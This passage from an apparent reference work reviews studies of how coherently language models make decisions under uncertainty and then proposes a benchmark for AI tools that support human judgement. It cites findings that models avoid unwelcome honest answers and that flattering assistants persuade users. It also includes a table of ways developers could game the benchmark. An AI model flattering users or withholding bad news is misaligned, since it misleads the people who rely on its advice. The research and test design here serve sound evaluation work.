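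Temperature may still have affected Claude's results. Helzner calculates that the claims test could reliably detect only a decline of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's. The results also do not show that either model is more rational, because Helzner supports comparing α only within the same design.

Another reason for caution about what α measures is that the statistical model of beliefs in the claims task had 64 adjustable numbers for 30 claims. With that many, the model could give each claim any expected utility, limited only by its starting assumptions. A system that always forwarded the claim with the longest description could therefore appear highly sensitive to expected utility. In this form, the test mostly measures whether a system ranks the claims the same way each time, which is a much weaker property than responding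 sensibly to probabilities and stakes.

### What newer tests find

Recent studies generally find that more capable models choose more coherently. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. On questions from Quora, circular preferences became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). The trend was similar for professional tasks, but it became weak and statistically insignificant when models that strongly favored one position in the list were excluded.

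In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose investment portfolios without reasoning first. The models ranked portfolios consistently in 86–100% of the scorable sets of three, and when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, they chose it. But adding an obviously inferior third portfolio changed their odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. GPT-4o scored only 0.30 on this test, where 1 is perfect.

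Helzner's method uses the softmax rule, which assumes that extra options leave those odds unchanged. If the odds do change, the estimate of α may partly reflect a poor choice of statistical model. Helzner's checks found no systematic misfit, but they did not test this assumption directly.

Other researchers avoid confusing beliefs with utilities by asking models for their beliefs and stating the payoffs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models decisions such as whether to offer a student academic support. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out, so support is worthwhile when the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If a model estimates the chance at 40% and recommends doing nothing, its recommendation is inconsistent with its estimate,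 whether or not the student drops out.

When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their probabilities also shifted when the payoffs appeared, although the evidence about the student had not changed. Writing out the reasoning first cut the contradictions to 5–8% in three of the models. Training on worked calculations brought the same three below 2% on familiar problems, but two of them then did worse than before on types of payoff not included in the training.

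The strongest models seem to do much better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for 16 different judgements about each case, in subjects ranging from kidney disease to a game of hidden roles. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was presented as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

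*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results from tests of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

### Coherent and wrong

A coherent system can still make bad decisions if it is badly misinformed. In the earlier treatment example, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk of illness is above 0.2. Suppose a system always estimates a patient's risk at a third of its true value. It puts a patient with a risk of 0.3 at 0.1 and recommends no treatment, for an expected loss of 10 points. Its sensitivity is as high as possible because its choices fit its estimates perfectly. Tossing a coin would have a sensitivity of zero but would lose only 5 points on average.

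Asking a system for its beliefs doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success. But a model that claimed a 90% chance and succeeded half the time could pass the same test while losing money on half its contracts. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures test for coherence rather than accuracy.

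Coherent choices can also serve the wrong aims. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. An adviser with that habit could be perfectly consistent and still fail the people who most need to hear bad news. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and these utilities predicted about 94% of new choices. A model that consistently values some nationalities' lives above others scores high on a measure of coherence.

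Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons against texts written for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better when prompted. Coherent choices in a test may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere.

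### Disputes about the standard

Some careful people reject expected utility itself. The best-known challenge comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described a pair of choices usually given like this:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

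Many people take the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million). The second implies the opposite, so no set of utilities explains both choices.

Ellsberg's challenge concerns probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. An expected-utility maximizer would have this preference only if red and black each had less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn, which is impossible because one of them must be drawn.

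Other theories of rational choice permit these patterns. Under *maxmin expected utility*, a decision-maker who can't settle on one set of probabilities judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the sets they consider possible, which favors the urn with known odds. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained Allais's pattern by dropping the assumption that a decision-maker can compare any two options. A cautious insurer might defend its choices in either way and still get a low score for sensitivity.

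The value of α might also be high. In Helzner's urn task, the method can treat caution about unknown odds as a pessimistic belief, which leaves α high, or as random error, which lowers it. Helzner therefore draws no conclusions from the task about how the models handle unknown odds.

Helzner answers the wider objection by arguing that the measure is meant for evaluators who have adopted expected utility as their standard. It shows how closely choices follow that standard, which need not be the only correct one. An evaluator could build a similar measure for maxmin expected utility, though it would be harder to compute. The method does not work for Levi's theory, because that theory does not give each option a single value.

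This is a fair reply, but the evaluator still has to justify the standard for the decision at hand. That is fairly easy for an insurer with thousands of small claims, where average results matter most, but harder for a single decision with unknown odds and a ruinous worst case.

### Coherence alongside accuracy

Helzner recommends coherence as a supplement to accuracy. The main advantage of checking coherence is speed. Suppose an insurer states that a needless referral to a specialist costs $1,000 and a missed complex claim costs $9,000. A referral is then worthwhile when the chance that a claim is complex is above 10%. If a system puts that chance at 25% but recommends ordinary handling, the insurer can spot the contradiction the same day. By the system's estimate, ordinary handling would cost an average of $1,500 more than a referral (0.25 × $9,000 − 0.75 × $1,000).

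But if the true chance is 5%, ordinary handling was the right choice, and changing only the recommendation to make the system coherent would make the decision worse. To find out whether to correct the probability or the recommendation, the insurer has to compare the system's probabilities with what happens to many claims. It also has to check that the $1,000 and $9,000 figures reflect what it cares about, because a coherence test can't show whether they leave out the cost to the customer.

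## A proposed benchmark for AI tools that support judgement

Epistemic tools, such as forecasting or research assistants, are meant to improve what their users believe and how they reason. Most proposed tests of these tools measure only the quality of the AI system's answers, not whether its users make better decisions.

### Tests of the AI system alone

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, proposes "epistemic virtue evals", a public set of tests of whether an AI system reasons honestly and carefully. In some, called *flip tests*, evaluators ask a question twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as which company holds a view or which answer the user hopes to hear. In others, evaluators score the system's probabilities with proper scoring rules, or list every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each one against sources.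 Forethought also suggests changing the methods from time to time, so that developers can't simply train for them.

The open test set epistemic-bench has seven measures much like these, with 14 to 30 questions each. In its test for flattery, the system answers 20 neutrally worded questions, then answers them again after being told which answer the user wants. The test measures how often the system switches to that answer. The scores on the site are only demonstrations so far, and a private set of questions that developers can't train on is still pending.

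Sets this small can separate only very different systems. If a system gives in to the user 10% of the time, 20 questions measure that rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A system can also score perfectly on calibration when its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure compares confidence with accuracy among answers given at similar confidence, so a system that gets 70% of questions right and reports 70% confidence every time would get a perfect score. The site also reports a Brier score, which would be better for a system whose confidence did distinguish them.

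In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask for competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors" from AI systems that produce and spread knowledge. They offer a framework of principles but no test.

Good answers from a system don't guarantee good decisions by its users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time and the most flattering version 8.7%. Yet when 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The study shows that a large difference on a test of the model can make no detectable difference to a user's work. It doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because short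 emails give a factually reliable assistant little chance to help.

Asking users what they think of a tool is no substitute. In the same study, people rated the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

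### What people can do after the tool is gone

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol for testing the users themselves. People practice judging whether claims are true, and after a delay of, for example, 7 to 14 days they judge new claims without AI. Researchers assign them at random to one of four kinds of practice:

- The AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person answers.
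- The AI shows evidence, and the person must answer before seeing the verdict.
- The person checks claims without AI.
- The person spends the same time on something unrelated.

The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* is people's accuracy on the later test after one kind of practice minus their accuracy after another. The *Tool-Removal Cost* is their accuracy with the tool minus their accuracy without it. Evaluators measure this soon after practice by making the tool available at random.

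Trattner illustrates a pattern called "verification on loan" with an invented example. Later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no practice. The tool also adds 20 points whenever it is available. The AI users learned more than people who had no practice, but no more than they would have by checking claims themselves.

The evidence on lasting effects is mixed enough to justify a test. In a study Trattner cites, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centers adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain that drop. In an experiment on another task, AI helped people while they used it, and researchers detected no later loss of skill.

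A first study along these lines assigned 552 US adults to three of the conditions, and 474 returned after a median of eight days. People who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and may have done worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The study could not measure the Tool-Removal Cost properly because everyone had the tool for the first four claims of that test and lost it for the last four, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference.

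Trattner's protocol has no AI-alone baseline, so it can't show whether people with the tool do better than the tool alone. Its main measure is accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally serious. The protocol records which sources people open but doesn't calculate how valuable each one was.

### Cases with known odds

The design that follows is this reference's own proposal, which combines the delayed test with methods from the earlier cases. Nobody has run it.

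Each case is a decision problem with stated payoffs and a probability that the designers know, which is easiest to arrange by generating the cases on a computer. The earlier treatment example would work, with 80 points for treating any patient, 100 for not treating a healthy one and 0 for not treating an ill one. Half the simulated patients could have a 5% risk of illness and the other half a 35% risk. Participants see a description and test results, and must judge the risk from these.

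Not treating is worth 95 points on average for low-risk patients and 65 for high-risk ones. The wrong choice therefore loses 15 points on average for either kind of patient, and the right choice loses none. Researchers score every choice this way, whatever happens to the patient. This removes luck from the score, as in evaluations of poker decisions, but here the odds are known exactly.

Each case also hides some facts, and the person loses 2 points for each one they open. One is an enzyme level that shows which kind of patient this is. Before opening it, the person must decide using the average risk of 20%, at which both choices are worth 80 points. Afterwards, the best choice is worth 95 half the time and 80 half the time, or 87.5 on average. Knowing the enzyme level adds 7.5 points on average, far more than the 2 points lost by opening it.

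Another hidden fact, a second enzyme level, resembles the first but only changes a 5% risk to 4% or 6% and a 35% risk to 30% or 40%. It can't change the decision of someone who knows the first level, so it is worth nothing to them. To someone who doesn't, it is worth 1.5 points, which is still less than the points deducted for opening it. A good tool should lead people to open the first fact and skip the second.

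### Comparison groups

Researchers randomly assign participants to four groups: no tool, the tool, a deliberately degraded tool and a placebo. The degraded tool looks and sounds the same as the normal one but gives more wrong advice. If people do as well with the degraded tool as with the normal one, something other than the quality of the advice helped them. This group is useful because, in the forecasting experiment, the good and biased assistants reduced errors by about the same amount.

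The placebo is labelled as AI and offers general encouragement but no information about the case. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that an AI label on a computer mouse raised people's expectations but not their performance. A label could matter more for decisions that improve with extra thought. In a trial of AI advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching and judging.

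That trial, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), also shows the value of an "always follow the AI" baseline. Five experts rated every possible treatment in six complex cases without seeing the AI's advice, and 228 critical care physicians then chose treatments. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have given 31.8%, so the physicians improved on the AI's advice. But physicians without advice made an optimal choice 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

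When the recommendation in that trial was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it, and these choices were optimal far more often than ones further away. Measuring agreement with a simple count of accepted recommendations would have missed this difference, because both kinds of choice would have counted as rejections.

The benchmark includes "AI alone" as a separate baseline from "always follow". "AI alone" is the score the tool would get by choosing from the full case, while "always follow" is the score people would get by following all of its advice. The two scores can differ with a chatbot, because a person may leave out an important fact when asking for advice.

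### Wrong advice and bad luck

Each participant in the main session judges 24 cases. In four of them, picked at random for each person, researchers replace the tool's advice with a persuasive argument for the wrong choice. The tool should write these arguments, so that a change of style doesn't give them away. Researchers tell participants about the deception afterwards.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* how much people's resistance to persuasion depends on feedback. They had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of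 the time and the reliable one 38%. Flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success.

A benchmark that revealed the correct choice after each case would therefore make people look more discerning than they are in most real work. In the proposed benchmark, participants see what happened to the patient but not which choice was right. The computer draws each outcome at the true odds, so 65% of high-risk patients turn out to be healthy, and sound advice to treat them often looks needless. Different people see different outcomes for the same case, so researchers can compare people who followed the same good advice with different results and check whether bad luck made them less willing to follow the tool next time.

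### First answers and the later test

The software records each person's first answer, the facts they open, their messages to the tool and their final choice. From the first answers, researchers can tell whether the tool corrected mistakes or just endorsed them, and can separate reliance loss from discrimination loss. The benchmark leaves out graded essays, because graders can reward essays for being complete, and uses coherence only as an early check.

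One to two weeks later, participants judge 20 new cases without AI. Some of these should have different payoffs, so that someone who has memorized "treat when the enzyme is high" will make mistakes that someone who understands the trade-off will avoid.

For tools that people use for months, a single later test is not enough. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes starting and stopping the tool at different times for different people. This separates the *habituation effect* (how results with the tool change as people get used to it) from the *skilling effect* (how people who lose the tool compare with people who never had it). Of the 274 trials the paper reviews, only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use. The paper also shows that switching the tool on and off from case to case can give biased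 results, because what people learn in one case affects the next. In the benchmark proposed here, each participant therefore stays in one group for the whole first session.

### Four tools, three rankings

Suppose researchers first run an ordinary trial in which everyone has already opened the useful fact and judges the same 20 patients, ten at low risk and ten at high risk. On average, 3.5 of the ten high-risk patients would be ill, but this time only one is, and none of the low-risk patients are. In a group of ten high-risk patients, one or none will be ill about 9% of the time.

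Without a tool, people make the right choice 60% of the time for both kinds of patient. The four tools are:

- **Lucky.** It always advises against treatment. Its users leave 90% of low-risk and 80% of high-risk patients untreated.
- **Flattering.** It endorses the user's first answer, and the user keeps it.
- **Blindly followed.** Its advice is right 80% of the time for both kinds of patient, and users always obey.
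- **Helpful.** Its advice is equally accurate, but it also shows people how to check it. They follow right advice 95% of the time and reject wrong advice 60% of the time.

The first two columns of results come from the ordinary trial. The others are expected losses, so lower is better, and the last two use invented results for the planted advice and the later test:

| Tool | Average outcome | Agreement | Loss, ordinary cases | Loss, planted wrong advice | Loss later, no tool |
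|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 88.0 | – | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Lucky | 93.0 | 85% | 6.75 | 12.0 | 6.75 |
| Flattering | 88.0 | 100% | 6.0 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Blindly followed | 89.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Helpful | 89.4 | 84% | 1.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The lucky tool ranks first by a wide margin when tools are scored on outcomes, although its users make worse decisions than people with no tool. Recruiting more participants would not correct this, because they would all judge the same unusually healthy patients. The flattering and blindly followed tools tie for first when tools are scored on agreement, and the helpful tool comes last. Scoring on expected loss in ordinary cases puts the helpful tool first, then the blindly followed tool, the flattering tool and the lucky tool.

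The flattering tool is an extreme case. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but still improved people's accuracy on average when there was a right answer. A benchmark should therefore penalize flattery only to the extent that it makes decisions worse.

The helpful tool's lead over the blindly followed one depends on how often the advice is wrong. If that share is *q*, blind followers lose 15*q* on average, and the helpful tool's users lose

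15 × [0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.4 × *q*].

The two are equal when *q* is about 7.7%. If a tool is right more often than that, its users would do better on ordinary cases by obeying it without question. The planted advice would still show how badly they would do if the tool failed or someone tampered with it, so researchers should report those losses separately. Averaging them with the results from ordinary cases would make the ranking depend on how much advice the designers had planted.

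The helpful tool's users also judge advice better than many real users do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw explanations followed right advice 74.6% of the time and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, those rates would give a loss of 4.9, which is worse than always following the tool's advice. A new tool could easily fail this benchmark by giving people reasons to doubt its good advice.

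### How developers could game it

Developers will train for any measure that affects sales. Each measure needs another that would expose the trick:

| Measure | How a developer could game it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with the tool | Train the AI on similar cases and have it simply tell people what to choose | Planted wrong advice, later test |
| Resistance to wrong advice | Put strong warnings on every recommendation | Expected loss on ordinary cases |
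| Useful facts opened | Tell people which boxes to open without explaining why | Later test in which different facts matter |
| Lead over the degraded tool | Supply a useless degraded version | Comparison with no tool |
| Lead over "always follow" | Make the advice worse, so that people have more to correct | Expected loss with the tool |
| Later test without the tool | Turn the tool into a slow course that doesn't help with the decision at hand | Expected loss with the tool, time per case |

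Suppose the warnings make people reject 60% of all advice, right or wrong. These people reject planted wrong advice as often as the helpful tool's users do. But if the tool is right 80% of the time, they make the right choice in only 44% of ordinary cases (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6). Their expected loss is 8.4, which is worse than with no tool.

A demanding tool could also score well on the later test by driving weaker users away. Suppose half the users choose correctly 50% of the time and the other half 70%. If half of the weaker group never returns, the average rises from 60% to about 63%, although nobody has learned anything. Researchers should therefore report how many people return from each group and, as Trattner recommends, estimate the effect for everyone they assigned, checking how the missing people might have changed it.

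A single overall score would make gaming easier, because a large gain on one measure could hide a failure on another. It would be better to publish the measures separately and not rank any tool whose users do worse on ordinary cases than people working without it.

### Objections to the design

Results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real work, since results can change even within one disease. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their AI on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients, its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions. But in six complex cases, always following the AI would have given worse results than physicians achieved alone.

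A second set of cases, drawn from real records, would help evaluators check the simulated results. If the tools ranked differently on the two sets, evaluators would know not to trust the simulated results for that kind of work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks among the threats to such studies and recommends stating the users, tasks and AI version to which a result applies. Even cases from records would leave out the interruptions and consequences of a real clinic, so a good score would be a reason to run a field trial but could not replace it.

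**Estimating the probabilities.** Real records don't include true probabilities, so someone has to estimate them. If a language model makes the estimates, a tool built on the same model may score well because it makes the same mistakes. The Go engine raises the same problem. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes the wider problem as a regress, in which errors in AI judges may grow as people use those judges to build new ones.

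Designers should estimate the odds from what happened to many similar patients, and use only cases where a moderate error in that estimate wouldn't change the right decision. If 35% of 400 similar patients were ill, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the risk is very likely between 30% and 40%, safely above the treatment threshold of 20%. Leaving out close calls loses little, because at a risk of 22% the wrong choice has an expected loss of only 2 points. But deciding which patients are similar takes judgement, and the benchmark can't score one-off decisions, such as whether to start a war, because there aren't hundreds of similar cases to estimate the odds from.

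Payoffs that reflect a different patient's values can reverse the ranking. For the earlier patient who dreads the side effects, treatment is worth only 65. At a risk of 35%, treating and not treating are now equally good, and treating a low-risk patient by mistake loses 30 points instead of 15. If people's choices stay the same, the lucky tool now has the lowest expected loss because it always advises against treatment. Its loss is 1.5, compared with 1.8 for the helpful tool and 3.0 for the blindly followed one.

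The benchmark should therefore vary the payoffs between cases and show them to both the person and the tool. A tool that gives the same advice whatever the payoffs will do badly in some cases. This design tests whether people can act on stated values, but not whether a tool helps them work out their own, which is often the hardest part of a real decision.

### How many cases and people

Suppose the smallest effect worth detecting is a 10-point rise in the share of right choices, from 65% to 75%. This is equal to 1.5 points of expected loss and slightly smaller than the helpful tool's gain on the later test. The number of people needed in each group is about

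*n* = 2σ² / [(0.10/3.65)² − τ²/*J*].

Here σ² is the variance of one person's share of right choices, *J* is the number of different cases, and τ is how much the tool's effect varies from case to case. The figure 3.65 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at a significance level of 0.005, the standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

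Each person answers 20 ordinary cases in the first session and 20 in the second. Answers by the same person tend to be alike, and Sivaraman and colleagues planned for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. With a correlation of 0.2 and an average of 70% right,

σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 + 19 × 0.2)/20 = 0.0504.

A pilot would have to measure τ. If it is 15 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Different cases | People per group |
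|---|---|
| 40 | 540 |
| 60 | 270 |
| 120 | 180 |
| 240 | 150 |

With fewer than 30 cases, the result would depend too much on which cases the designers chose, however many people took part. A first version should therefore have about 120 cases, with each person receiving a random selection and never the same case twice.

The benchmark needs 180 people per group to finish the later test. In Trattner's illustration, 86% of people returned. At that rate, each group would need about 210 recruits (180/0.86), or 840 across all four groups. Each further tool would need another 210 people, plus 210 more for its degraded version. If the correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.2, about 320 people per group, rather than 180, would need to finish.

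These numbers also depend on nobody in the group without a tool secretly using a chatbot. If a fifth of them did and gained the full benefit, the difference between the groups would shrink from 10 points to 8, and about 280 people in each group would need to finish the study. Researchers should monitor for this and keep the same version of the AI throughout.

Professionals would cost far more to recruit than members of the public. If the two sessions take about an hour in total, 840 members of the public at $15 an hour would cost roughly $12,600, probably less than writing and checking the cases. Sivaraman and colleagues offered physicians $75 for a study with a median length of 18 minutes, and the physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. At that pace, 44 cases would take 78 minutes, and at the same rate of pay 840 physicians would cost about $270,000. Physicians would also be hard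 to find. The sepsis trial drew 247 participants from lists of 1,691 physicians, and at that rate researchers would need a list of about 5,750 to recruit 840.

Testing the design on the public first, with simulated cases, would be sensible. A professional version could then drop the placebo and degraded groups and compare only the tool with no tool, which would halve the cost. This comparison would show whether professionals decide better with the tool, but not whether the quality of its advice was the reason.
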